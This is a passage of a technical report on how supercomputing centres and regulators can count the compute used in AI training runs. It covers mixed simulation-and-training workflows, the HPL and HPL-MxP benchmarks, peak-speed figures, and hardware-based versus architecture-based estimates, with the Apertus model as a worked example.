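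Other workflows divide their machines differently. *In-Transit Data Transport Strategies for Coupled AI-Simulation Workflow Patterns* (2025) describes a workflow on Aurora in which a fluid-flow simulation and the neural network learning from it each use half of every node. *An Active Learning-Based Streaming Pipeline for Reduced Data Training* (2025) describes a workflow for analyzing neutron experiments that ran its simulations on CPU cores and trained the model on GPUs.

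| Workflow | Machine | Simulation | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rao and colleagues, largest job | Frontier | 1,024 nodes | 32 nodes |
| Kelling and colleagues | Frontier | 4 of 8 graphics dies on each node | 4 of 8 graphics dies on each node |
| Fluid flow | Aurora | 6 of 12 graphics tiles on each node | 6 of 12 graphics tiles on each node |
| Neutron experiments | Polaris and Perlmutter | 24 processor cores on Polaris, 56 on Perlmutter | One graphics chip and two processor cores per training process |

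Node-hours alone can separate simulation from training only in Rao and colleagues' workflow, and even there the centre needs a breakdown of the job's total. The team had planned to submit the simulations and the training as separate jobs, but such jobs cannot use Frontier's fastest method of exchanging data, so they ran everything as steps of one job. A record that lists only jobs would show 1,056 nodes without dividing them between simulation and training. In the other workflows, each node did both kinds of work, so the centre would need to know which chips did which work.

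Training's share of node-hours may also differ from its share of operations. Training was only about 31% as efficient with 256 simulations as with eight, mainly because the copies of the network spent more time exchanging updates. The job occupied the training nodes throughout, including while they waited, but a count of training operations should include only the arithmetic.

### Networks inside a solver

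Some researchers train a network to replace part of a solver, the program that solves a simulation's equations. The network might estimate the effect of turbulence too small for the simulation's grid to capture. Training it counts under both tests because it updates the network's parameters. Once the network is finished, running simulations with it is inference and doesn't count under either test, even if the simulations run for years and use far more operations than the training did.

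The boundary is less obvious when the solver is part of the training. A developer may run the solver for several steps with the partly trained network inside it, compare the result with a more accurate simulation, and pass the error back through all those steps to correct the network. The solver's operations are part of the calculation that updates the parameters, and they depend on the network's current state, so they should count under both tests even though most of them are ordinary physics calculations. The more accurate simulation is training data, and the rules for simulated data apply to it.

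*Learning the Entropic Relaxation* (2026) shows how such compute use appears in a centre's records. It describes a learned solver for coarse grids, which its developers trained on single Frontier nodes. Long training stages ran as several consecutive jobs, each resuming from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The developers added up the jobs' running times and reported the total in node-hours and in graphics-die-hours, at eight per node-hour. A centre that assessed each job separately would underestimate the compute used in the whole run.

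Training began with a separate "stability model". If that is an auxiliary model whose parameters do not end up in the finished solver, the Commission's list lets the developers leave its training out of the count. Erben and colleagues would usually leave it out too, but they make an exception for two models that train each other. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images or weather maps, another tries to spot the fakes, and each improves in response to the other. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both networks, but the Commission's list has no such exception.

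### Discarded runs and tests

Developers usually train a model more than once before they have the version they want. The compute figures in *Learning the Entropic Relaxation* are averages over four runs, each with a different random starting point (seed). If the developers release one of the four models, only that run counts as its training compute. The centre's records for the project would include all four runs and any earlier trials.

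Both tests exclude abandoned experiments. Erben and colleagues argue that trial runs contribute to general knowledge, as earlier published research does, and recommend counting only the final run. The European Commission excludes abandoned experiments because people, not the model, learned from them, but it counts discarded samples when the data generation as a whole succeeded. If a laboratory generates a million examples and trains on only 100,000 of them, it must count the compute used to generate all million. If it discards the whole batch because the method failed, it doesn't count any of that compute.

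Deciding which run is final requires knowing which checkpoint each run started from. Rao and colleagues ran a series of jobs with 8 to 128 simulations, each continuing from the model the previous job had trained, but they started the job with 256 simulations from the initial checkpoint. The last model in the series would therefore include the training from every job except the largest. A model from the largest job would include only that job's training and whatever had produced the initial checkpoint.

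Crashes cause a smaller problem. If a job stops between checkpoints, the next job repeats the work done since the last checkpoint. The lost updates are not part of the final model, so neither test appears to require counting them. An estimate based on the number of chips and hours used will include them unless the developer subtracts them.

Evaluation does not count, even if it involves fitting parameters. To find out what their network had learned, Rao and colleagues froze it and fitted a linear formula with 1,202 parameters that predicted the energy of the accelerated electrons from the network's internal values. Fitting the formula was training in a narrow sense, but it did not change the network and was used only to examine it.

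Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. This would exempt many small fine-tuning steps, but not a data-generating simulation that used most of the machine, if the regulator had decided that such simulations count.

### Weather, protein and other specialised models

Fitting a weather or protein model to data counts as training under both tests, because the computer adjusts the model's parameters. Such a model usually falls outside the EU thresholds because it does not meet the legal definition of a general-purpose model. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations specifically to predict weather or simulate physical systems. That is ten times the lower threshold, but the model is not general-purpose because it has none of the required kinds of output and can do only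 a narrow set of tasks.

The presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 operations applies only to general-purpose models, so a weather model trained with 10^26 operations would still be exempt. The exemption depends on what the model can do, not on where its data came from. A model that learned from the same weather data but could also answer written questions on many subjects would probably be a general-purpose model. Because the Commission allows exceptions to its criterion, a very broad scientific model could also count as general-purpose without generating language or images.

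If such a model qualifies, the origin of its training data again affects how much compute counts. Weather models often learn from public reconstructions of past weather, which forecasting centres make by combining observations with simulations. The compute used to make these reconstructions does not count under either test. Developers of protein models sometimes train on structures that an earlier version of the model predicted. Those predictions come from forward passes, so the Commission would count the compute used to make them if the data is private, while Erben and colleagues would probably treat the predictions as reusable data and leave that compute out.

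A cap on all AI training would cover specialised models unless its drafters exempted them, so a weather service could breach it with a model that can only forecast weather. Inspectors would not need to judge how general a model was, but they would need a firm definition of AI training. Weather centres, for example, adjust the starting conditions of a conventional forecast until it fits recent observations, and some use much the same mathematics as neural network training. But the numbers they adjust describe the atmosphere on a particular day and are not the parameters of a model that anyone will reuse. Erben and colleagues' question about updates to the final model's parameters would exclude this work, while a cap on any large calculation that fits numbers to data would include it.

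## What a TOP500 rating says about AI training speed

After identifying which jobs were training, a centre still needs to know how fast the machine ran them. The best-known measure of a supercomputer's speed, its HPL score on the TOP500, comes from solving equations in FP64. A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, mostly uses shorter number formats, which makes it closer to AI training. The ratio of HPL-MxP to HPL scores is less than four on some machines and more than ten on others, so no fixed factor converts one score into the other.

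### HPL

High Performance Linpack (HPL) times a computer while it solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns. In a dense system, nearly every unknown appears in every equation, so the coefficients fill a square table, or matrix, with n rows and n columns.

The computer uses elimination, as a pupil would with two or three equations. It subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others to remove the first unknown from them. It then uses the second equation to remove the second unknown from the equations below, and so on until the last equation has only one unknown. It solves that equation and works back up through the others. If the computer keeps the multiples it used, it has two triangular matrices, L and U, whose product is the original matrix, which is why the method is called LU factorisation. Before each elimination, the computer swaps rows so that it divides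 by the largest coefficient available, because dividing by a small one would magnify rounding errors. These swaps, called partial pivoting, take time on a large machine because the rows have to move between nodes.

The number of operations follows from the method. When m unknowns remain, removing one of them changes about m² coefficients, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Adding up 2m² for every m from n down to 1 gives about (2/3)n³. Working back up adds only a multiple of n², which is negligible when n is in the millions. The score is then:

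Rmax = (2/3)n³ / running time

Operators may try several values of n and report the highest speed. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* fixes the operation count, requires FP64, and bans shortcuts such as Strassen's method, which multiplies large matrices with fewer operations than the usual method. Without the ban, a team could count operations its machine hadn't performed.

*HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) gives n as 28,773,888 for Aurora's best run. Under the formula, that run counts as 1.59 × 10^22 operations, and at 1.012 exaFLOP/s it must have taken about four hours and twenty minutes. The matrix alone filled 6.6 petabytes of memory.

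The list also gives each machine's theoretical peak, Rpeak, which TOP500 calculates from the advertised clock rate. Rpeak is also an FP64 figure, so it doesn't show the machine's 16-bit peak. Rmax is 82% of Rpeak on JUPITER, 80% on LineShine and 51% on Aurora.

These percentages are a poor guide to how efficiently the chips worked. Aurora's Rpeak apparently covers all 10,624 of its nodes, since its 9,264,128 listed cores come to exactly 872 per node, but the benchmark used only 9,234 nodes. About 13% of the peak therefore came from nodes the benchmark didn't use. Goto and colleagues add that Aurora's Rpeak includes the FP64 speed of its conventional processors, which they used mainly to coordinate the graphics chips.

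### HPL-MxP

HPL-MxP also solves a dense system of equations, but it does the factorisation in a short format and then repairs the answer. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, describe the combination of low-precision LU factorisation and iterative refinement. The steps are:

1. Factorise the matrix in a short format, such as BF16, and use L and U to get a rough solution.
2. Put the rough solution into the original equations, in FP64, to see how far each one is from balancing.
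3. Use L and U again to turn those errors into a correction.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the solution is as accurate as FP64 would have made it.

The benchmark's refinement method, GMRES, computes the best combination of all the corrections so far rather than adding only the latest one. Each round takes a multiple of n² operations, so nearly all the arithmetic is in the low-precision factorisation.

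The score divides the same (2/3)n³ operations as in HPL by the total time, including refinement. Lockwood, in *HPL MxP*, objects that the machine never performs those operations in FP64. The score is the FP64 speed that would have been needed to solve the same problem in the same time. The objection matters to a scientist who wants to know how fast a simulation will run, but it matters much less for training thresholds, because the machine does perform about (2/3)n³ operations and their format makes no difference if all formats count equally.

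Lockwood's other complaint, that HPL-MxP uses easier problems, is more relevant. The rules on the benchmark's website, HPL-AI, require each number on the matrix's diagonal to equal the combined size of all the others in its row. This lets the computer safely skip pivoting, which would require sending rows across the network. Some of the gain over HPL therefore comes from reduced communication, not shorter numbers.

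The rules also let teams choose the short format. HPL-AI's *HPL-MxP Mixed-Precision Benchmark* describes it only as "likely 16-bit". The table in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists two scores for ABCI 3.0, a Japanese machine, and one is almost twice the other. An 8-bit run and a 16-bit run would produce that gap, but the table does not give the formats. Anyone estimating training speed from an HPL-MxP score needs to know which format the team chose.

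On Aurora, the team stored the matrix in BF16, which takes a quarter of the memory of FP64, so a matrix with twice as many rows and columns fitted in about the same 6.7 petabytes. The run was credited with 1.28 × 10^23 operations in roughly three hours. That exceeds the lower EU threshold of 10^23, although the run did not train a model.

### Scores of the five exascale machines

| Machine | Main chips | HPL, Rmax (exaFLOP/s) | FP64 peak, Rpeak (exaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP divided by HPL |
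| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LineShine | LX2 processors | 2.198 | 2.736 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 1.809 | 2.821 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Frontier | AMD MI250X | 1.353 | 2.056 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Aurora | Intel Data Center GPU Max | 1.012 | 1.980 | 11.64 | 11.5 |
| JUPITER Booster | Nvidia GH200 | 1.000 | 1.226 | 7.92 | 7.9 |

The scores are from the June 2026 list, with one more digit for Aurora's HPL-MxP score from Goto and colleagues. El Capitan's ratio also appears as 9.6 because the HPL-MxP table still divides by an earlier HPL score of 1.742 exaFLOP/s. El Capitan's operators remeasured it at 1.809 exaFLOP/s for TOP500's *November 2025* (2025).

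LineShine is the fastest machine on HPL but ranks fourth on HPL-MxP, at 7.9227 exaFLOP/s. JUPITER reaches 7.9221 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, with less than half of LineShine's HPL score and little more than a third of its power. Multiplying LineShine's HPL score by Aurora's ratio of HPL-MxP to HPL would give about 25 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision, more than three times what LineShine achieved.

LineShine's ratio is low because its processor-only design lacks dedicated low-precision hardware (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). A conventional processor can fit four 16-bit numbers in the space of one 64-bit number, so one would expect a gain of about four. Fugaku, a Japanese machine that also uses only processors, gains 4.5. AI accelerators have special circuits for multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers, which can be far more than four times as fast as their FP64 circuits. LineShine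 has less than half of El Capitan's speed on HPL-MxP, although *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) reports that it combines scientific computing with "intelligent computing capabilities".

The ratio differs even between machines with the same chip. HPC7, which belongs to the Italian energy company Eni, uses the same MI300A as El Capitan, but its ratio is 7.5. Frontier and Finland's LUMI both use the MI250X, but Frontier's ratio is 8.4 and LUMI's is 6.2. The teams may have spent different amounts of time on tuning, and the machines differ in size. The ratio can be much higher on newer AI hardware. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built from Nvidia B200 chips, ranks 21st on HPL but seventh on HPL-MxP, with a ratio of 24.4.

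### What limited Aurora

Goto and colleagues, most of whom work at Intel, describe how Aurora reached its scores. Each Aurora node has two processors and six graphics chips. In November 2023, the team ran HPL on 5,439 nodes and got 0.585 exaFLOP/s. In May 2024, it used 9,234 nodes and got 1.012 exaFLOP/s. On HPL-MxP, Aurora reached 10.6 exaFLOP/s with the same number of nodes that May, and 11.64 exaFLOP/s with 9,500 nodes that November.

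On the full HPL run, each node averaged 78.8% of the speed of a single node working alone. Much of the loss came late in the run. At first, the graphics chips spent most of their time multiplying large matrices, which they do well. Each elimination step leaves a smaller matrix, and the time needed for multiplication shrinks faster than the time needed to swap rows. Eventually the swaps took longer, and the machine's speed fell at about that point. Earlier studies of Frontier had found a different bottleneck, in factorising each narrow strip of columns while other parts of the machine waited.

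HPL-MxP avoids the row swaps, but it also slowed down as the remaining matrix shrank and communication took up more of the time.

Brief network interruptions were another problem. In some steps, a whole column of processes must exchange data before any of them can continue, so a delay to one process held up the others. The team replaced the most sensitive of these exchanges with direct messages between pairs of processes. A failed node could end the entire job, so operators tested the machine beforehand to find slow nodes and unstable links.

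Between May and November 2024, the HPL-MxP score rose by 9.8%. The extra nodes account for 2.9%, and speed per node rose by 6.7%. The clearest change between the runs was that the team switched on special low-precision circuits in the processors. The runs also differed in other ways, so Goto and colleagues treat 6.7% as an upper bound on the circuits' effect. They had too little time on the full machine to test each change separately.

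Aurora's team has not submitted a full-system score since November 2024 because the machine is now used for scientific work, so its rank on the 2026 lists reflects two-year-old software.

### Advertised "AI exaflops" and the 16-bit peak

A machine's publicity may also include a speed in "AI exaflops", which is often much higher than either benchmark score. This figure is a theoretical peak, usually for the shortest number format practical for AI, and it may also assume structured sparsity.

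Structured sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero. On Nvidia chips that support it, two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero, and skipping them halves the computing time. The advertised peak counts the skipped multiplications as if they had been performed, so it is twice the dense peak, which counts only operations actually performed. Training normally uses dense arithmetic, because the weights keep changing and forcing half of them to zero restricts what the model can learn.

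JUPITER is a convenient example because its graphics chips are of the same generation as the H100. The TOP500 counts both processor cores and the graphics chip's multiprocessors as cores. A GH200 has 72 processor cores and 132 multiprocessors, or 204 in all. Dividing JUPITER's 4,801,344 cores by 204 gives exactly 23,536 GH200s. At the H100's dense 16-bit (BF16) peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s each, their combined peak is about 23 exaFLOP/s. The real peak may be somewhat lower if the Jülich centre runs the chips more slowly to save power.

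| Speed of JUPITER | exaFLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| FP8 peak with structured sparsity (estimate) | 93 |
| FP8 peak, dense (estimate) | 47 |
| BF16 peak, dense (estimate) | 23 |
| HPL-MxP, measured | 7.92 |
| HPL, measured | 1.00 |

Both 93 exaflops and 1 exaflop are therefore correct ratings for JUPITER. The useful starting point is 23 exaflops for a training run in BF16 and 47 exaflops for one mostly in FP8.

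On Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026, peak speed is about 90 times the HPL score in FP8 and about 180 times in FP4. *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the HPL score as 220.79 petaFLOP/s, or 0.22 exaFLOP/s. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the machine has just over 4,000 AMD MI355X chips and peaks at 20 exaFLOP/s in FP8 and 40 in FP4.

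Assuming BF16 runs at half the speed of FP8, Lux's dense BF16 peak is about 10 exaFLOP/s if its 20 exaFLOP/s FP8 figure is dense, and about 5 exaFLOP/s if that figure assumes sparsity. Dividing 20 exaFLOP/s by the number of chips gives slightly under 5 petaFLOP/s per chip. Comparing this with the dense and sparse FP8 figures on AMD's data sheet should show which case applies.

The same method works for any machine whose chips are known. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's dense peak in the format used, and it ignores the machine's TOP500 rating. The TOP500 lists chip types but not their 16-bit peaks, which have to come from the manufacturers.

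### How HPL-MxP differs from training

Unlike a theoretical peak, HPL-MxP measures how well thousands of chips work together on low-precision arithmetic. Like training, it consists mostly of matrix multiplication. It differs from training in several other ways, some of which raise its score relative to training speed and some of which lower it.

Training requires the chip to fetch more data per operation than the benchmark does. Multiplying two square matrices with m rows takes about 2m³ operations on 2m² numbers, so the chip uses each number in more operations when the matrices are larger. Benchmark teams therefore choose the largest blocks that fit in memory. A training run uses smaller matrices set by the model's design. Between multiplications, it also performs steps such as rescaling a layer's output, where the chip does only a few operations on each number it fetches and may spend longer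 waiting for data than calculating.

Memory traffic can greatly slow a machine. *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (2025) finds that memory speed limits most simulations, and that only a few applications dominated by dense matrices have gained much from formats such as FP16. HPCG, another benchmark on the TOP500 site, solves equations in which most coefficients are zero, so the computer reuses little of the data it fetches from memory. El Capitan runs HPCG at 17.41 petaFLOP/s, less than 1% of its HPL speed. Training is much closer to HPL than to HPCG, but a design with many small steps makes it more like HPCG.

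Chips also exchange data differently in training than in HPL-MxP. In HPL-MxP, each node holds part of one huge matrix and passes strips of it to other nodes. In training, groups of chips often hold copies of the same model, work on different data and then average their updates. The amount they exchange depends on the size of the model and how the developers divide it among the chips, so a network that suits one job may slow the other.

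A benchmark run is also short. Aurora's runs took three or four hours, on nodes that operators had just checked, with software that Intel's engineers had adapted to the machine. A large training run can take weeks, during which some nodes will fail and the developers will lose time saving checkpoints and restarting. Developers also rely on general-purpose AI software, which may not be as well tuned to an unusual machine as the benchmark code.

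Training can run faster than the HPL-MxP score, even though these differences suggest it would be slower. JUPITER's score is only about 34% of its estimated BF16 peak, so a training run that reached 40% of that peak would be faster than the benchmark, at about 9.3 exaFLOP/s. Training can use more of the peak because it repeats much the same step throughout, whereas HPL-MxP ends with a long stretch in which the matrix is too small to keep the machine busy. Training in FP8 could increase this speed advantage if the benchmark run used 16-bit arithmetic.

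An HPL-MxP score is therefore a useful check on an estimate of training speed, but not a substitute for one. If a laboratory claims that a training run sustained several times its machine's HPL-MxP score, it has probably based the figure on a sparse peak or counted operations the machine never performed. A speed between half and twice the score would be unremarkable.

### Machines missing from the list

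The TOP500 depends on voluntary submissions, so a machine may be missing because its owner did not want to take part. The Next Platform (2025) named China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois as prominent absentees. LineShine, a Chinese system, appeared on the list in June 2026, but according to The Vanguard USA, the organisers received no results from any other big Chinese system for the November list. The list is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much computing China has.

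Commercial AI clusters are the larger omission from the TOP500, although a few companies submit scores, including Microsoft, whose Eagle is seventh. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the list's organisers, who put five American companies' share of the world's AI computing at 71% in late 2025. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest AI sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, have a combined 2,120,369 H100-equivalents. JUPITER has 23,536 chips, each roughly equal to an H100, so the two sites have about 90 times its capacity. The ratio could be half or twice that, depending on which number format Epoch AI used in its conversion.

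The list's combined score of 19.57 exaFLOP/s is a measured speed in FP64, so it should not be compared with a theoretical 16-bit peak for those two sites. At the H100's dense 16-bit rate, that peak would be about 2,100 exaFLOP/s, more than 100 times the list's combined score. On JUPITER, the theoretical 16-bit peak is 23 times the measured FP64 speed.

Some unlisted machines have HPL scores. The Next Platform notes that operators may run the benchmark while testing a new system even if they never submit the result. An inspector could ask for that score, but the number and type of chips would be more useful for estimating training compute.

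## Two ways to total the operations in a training run

A developer can calculate the total operations in a training run from the speed of the chips and the number of hours they ran, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The Swiss language model Apertus is a good test of both methods because its developers trained it on a public supercomputer and published most of the figures.

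*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of a model. The calculations below are for the larger version, which EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained on 15 trillion tokens. They used Alps, which has 10,752 GH200s, the same chip as in JUPITER.

### Counting from the hardware

The hardware-based estimate is:

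C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. A developer who knows only the total chip-hours can multiply them by 3,600 and use the result for N · L.

When the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission has developers apply the formula to each period separately and add the results. The Apertus team started with 2,048 chips and doubled the number to 4,096 after 4.4 trillion tokens. If each chip worked at the same speed throughout, applying the formula once, with 4,096 chips for the full length of the run, would overstate the total by almost 30%.

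Apertus used BF16, so H, the peak speed per chip, is about 989 trillion FLOP/s. The training run took about 6 million chip-hours, or 2.16 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At full peak speed, it would have performed 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the upper EU threshold, but the actual total depends on U, the fraction of peak speed achieved.

Utilisation is also the easiest term to get wrong. Many monitoring tools report "GPU utilisation" as the share of time a chip was running any program, which can be close to 100% even while the arithmetic units mostly wait for data. The Commission's guidelines describe U only as the average percentage of GPU utilisation, which a centre could easily read as the number on its monitoring screen. The formula needs the speed achieved divided by the theoretical peak, which is how Erben and colleagues define utilisation. They put the usual range for language models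 at 20% to 60%.

### Counting from the model

The architecture-based estimate is:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula applies to dense transformers, the standard design for language models, in which every parameter helps process every token.

The 6 is the same three multiplications and three additions per parameter as in the BitNet comparison. They come from matrix multiplication, because a transformer keeps nearly all its parameters in matrices. A matrix with a rows and b columns has a × b parameters, and multiplying it by a list of b inputs in the forward pass takes 2ab operations, or two per parameter. The backward pass needs two more calculations of the same size, one to pass the error back and one to calculate corrections to the parameters, which adds four operations per parameter. Adding up the operations for all the matrices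 gives 6P per token, or 6PD for D tokens. Applying the corrections takes a few more operations per parameter, but this happens only once per batch, and Apertus's batches held up to 16.8 million tokens.

For Apertus, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

For a mixture-of-experts model, P should be the number of parameters active for one token, because the model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Training a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion would give 3.6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they give the formula only for dense models.

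If a developer freezes some of the parameters during fine-tuning, the computer does not have to calculate corrections for them, and their coefficient falls from 6 to 4.

Long inputs add work that the formula leaves out. In a step called attention, the model compares each token with others in the same input, so the work per token grows with the length of the input. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore used a short script that adds up the operations in each part of the model. It gives 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about 7% more than 6PD, and nearly all of the difference comes from attention. That total is probably slightly too high, because the script counts comparisons between all pairs of tokens in an input, while Apertus compares a token only with earlier ones in the same document. Erben and colleagues found a similar gap for Meta's Llama 3.1, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple formula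 and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

Apertus's main training run used inputs of 4,096 tokens. The team later extended the model to inputs of 65,536 tokens. At that length, by the script's method, attention takes more operations than all the parameters combined, so the simple formula would miss more than half the operations.

The Commission's guidelines include a test for when attention is negligible, but the test appears to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, passes easily even for an input of 65,536 tokens, where a twelfth is about 5,500. The 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite for the formula, uses the model's width instead of its parameter count. The width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model.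 Apertus has a width of 8,192, which is far more than a twelfth of 4,096 tokens (about 340) but not much more than 5,500. For a developer who trains mostly on long inputs, the width is a better test than the parameter count, and counting attention directly is better still.

### How close Apertus came to the EU threshold

Both architecture-based estimates put Apertus at about two-thirds of 10^25. The hardware-based estimate can fall on either side.

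| Method | Assumptions | Total (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6PD | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Developers' script | Same, with attention | 6.74 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 6 million chip-hours, 33% utilisation | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 6 million chip-hours, 50% utilisation | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 90 days on 4,096 chips, 33% utilisation | 1.04 × 10^25 |

The 33% is calculated from the training speed. At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens per second, and each token took about 4.5 × 10^11 operations by the script's count, for a total of 3.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip.

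The 50% figure is an assumption from the European Commission's guidelines, which use it to calculate the compute for two small models from their chip-hours. A regulator who did the same for Apertus would conclude that it was above the threshold, although the developers' count is a third below it. The regulator's estimate would fall below the threshold if the assumed utilisation were under 47%. The guidelines put one of their two examples, an image model, at about 10^23 operations, which is the lower EU threshold. That model would also fall below its threshold if its real utilisation was under 46%.

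The last row of the table shows a subtler error, which is using values of L and U that cover different hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the model again, with the system already set up, would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. They report only 6 million for the main run, but that figure leaves out loading time, failures and downtime, while the 90-day estimate allows for overheads. The 33% describes chips that are busy training, so applying it to hours that include interruptions counts operations the chips never performed. Here the overcount is large enough that it puts the model above the threshold.

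With the same design and input length, Apertus would have reached the threshold of 10^25 operations at about 22 trillion tokens of training data. That amount is not unusual, since two of the small models in the Commission's guidelines used 36 trillion. The team first planned to use 9 trillion tokens, which by the simple formula would have taken 3.8 × 10^24 operations, and later decided to continue to 15 trillion. An estimate based on the original plan would have been 40% too low.

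Where the successor falls relative to the thresholds may therefore depend on its training data. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* reports that the new model was also trained on Alps, and the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) again lists a version with 70 billion parameters.

All these totals for the 2025 model cover only the main training run. Later stages of training would have to add 3.3 × 10^24 operations, almost half the main run's total, for the model to reach the threshold.

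### How far the methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods using 23 estimates from Epoch AI's database. The two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

The spread matters more than the average for a developer near a threshold. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the two methods never differed by more than a factor of two, but that limit is hard to reconcile with their own figures. If the larger estimate were always between one and two times the smaller, and averaged 1.4 times, the standard deviation could be at most about 0.5. Some of the 23 pairs of estimates probably differed by more than a factor of two.

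Part of the difference comes from work that only the hardware-based method counts. On the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, the team switched to FP8 for about 300 billion tokens, saw the model's error rise, and went back to an earlier checkpoint. The chip-hours include the discarded training, but a count based on the final 15 trillion tokens does not. Crashes, which came every few hours, also led to repeated work. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes for the large model at full scale, so each crash would mean repeating 12 minutes of work on average.

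Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. The geometric mean differs from each estimate by the same factor, whichever method gives the higher figure. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 1.18 times the lower estimate, and the higher estimate is about 1.18 times the mean.

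However, an average within 18% of both estimates can still be more than 18% from the truth. If one estimate is good and the other rests on a guess, the average is less accurate than the good estimate. For Apertus, the geometric mean of 6.3 × 10^24 and the 1.07 × 10^25 calculated from assumed utilisation is 8.2 × 10^24, about 22% above the developers' detailed count. The study is also inconsistent about the method, because its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which would give 7.9 × 10^24.

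The European Commission lets developers choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. If a developer reports fewer than 7.7 × 10^24 operations, the true total is below the upper threshold even if it is 30% higher than reported. Both architecture-based estimates for Apertus are therefore safely below the threshold. If the reported total is between 7.7 × 10^24 and about 1.4 × 10^25, the 30% margin means the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

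The freedom to choose between the two estimates can determine whether a training run exceeds the threshold. Suppose a developer estimates 9 × 10^24 operations from the model's design and 1.26 × 10^25 from the hardware. Both could be accurate to within 30%, because their ranges overlap. Under the Commission's rule, the developer can report the lower figure if it honestly considers that the better estimate. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, the figure would be 1.06 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

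The Commission's rule is the better one for developers with good records, since it lets them use their most reliable method. A second estimate is more useful as a check than as half of an average, but only if it is independent, and often it isn't. Developers commonly work out utilisation from training speed, as in the 33% above. If each chip processes r tokens per second, then:

U = 6 · P · r / H

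Putting this into the hardware formula gives N · L · H · U = 6 · P · (N · L · r). The peak rate, H, cancels out, and N · L · r is the number of tokens, D, so the result is 6PD again. The two estimates then agree whatever the true number of parameters is, and a developer who understated P would understate both by the same proportion. Comparing them is a real check only if at least one term comes from records kept by someone other than the developer.

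### What a centre's records can confirm

A supercomputing centre holds several records that the developer did not write. Most of them bear on the hardware formula.

| Record | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job log, with nodes and start and end times | N and L | Includes failed work and waiting |
| Node-hours charged to a project | N · L | Mixes training with other jobs |
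| Machine inventory and chip data sheets | H, once the number format is known | The developer chooses the format |
| Hardware counters | U | Include repeated and unrelated operations |
| Power readings | N · L, roughly | Chips also draw power while waiting |
| Training log and saved model | P and D | Usually the developer's own records |

Job logs are the strongest of these records. On Alps, no job could run for more than 48 hours, so the Apertus run was a chain of jobs, each submitting the next. The jobs shared a name and a user, which makes them easy to find and add up. Each node has four GH200s, so 6 million chip-hours should appear as about 1.5 million node-hours.

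Hardware counters record chip activity, such as how often the matrix circuits were in use. They are the only source for U that does not depend on the developer's description of the model. But they also count operations that the threshold excludes. For example, repeating the whole forward pass to save memory raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight, and developers are allowed to exclude the extra two.

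Electricity use is a much rougher guide. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the run used 5 gigawatt-hours, assuming each GH200 module drew 560 watts. Dividing the energy by the power gives 8.9 million chip-hours, which matches the 90-day estimate but not the 6 million hours of the main run. At 660 watts, the limit set on the modules, the result would be 7.6 million. The 5 gigawatt-hour figure is itself calculated. A meter reading would be better evidence, but an inspector would still need to know the average power per chip and how long the chips stood idle.

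The architecture formula depends on records that a centre does not normally keep. Apertus is an exception because its developers released the model, its intermediate checkpoints and the training code. Anyone can count the parameters in the released files. The number of tokens is the number of training steps multiplied by the batch size in tokens. Apertus trained on 4.4 trillion tokens in batches of 8.4 million and 10.6 trillion in batches of 16.8 million, which gives about 1.16 million steps, close to the 1.1 million the developers list.

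### Checking a declared total

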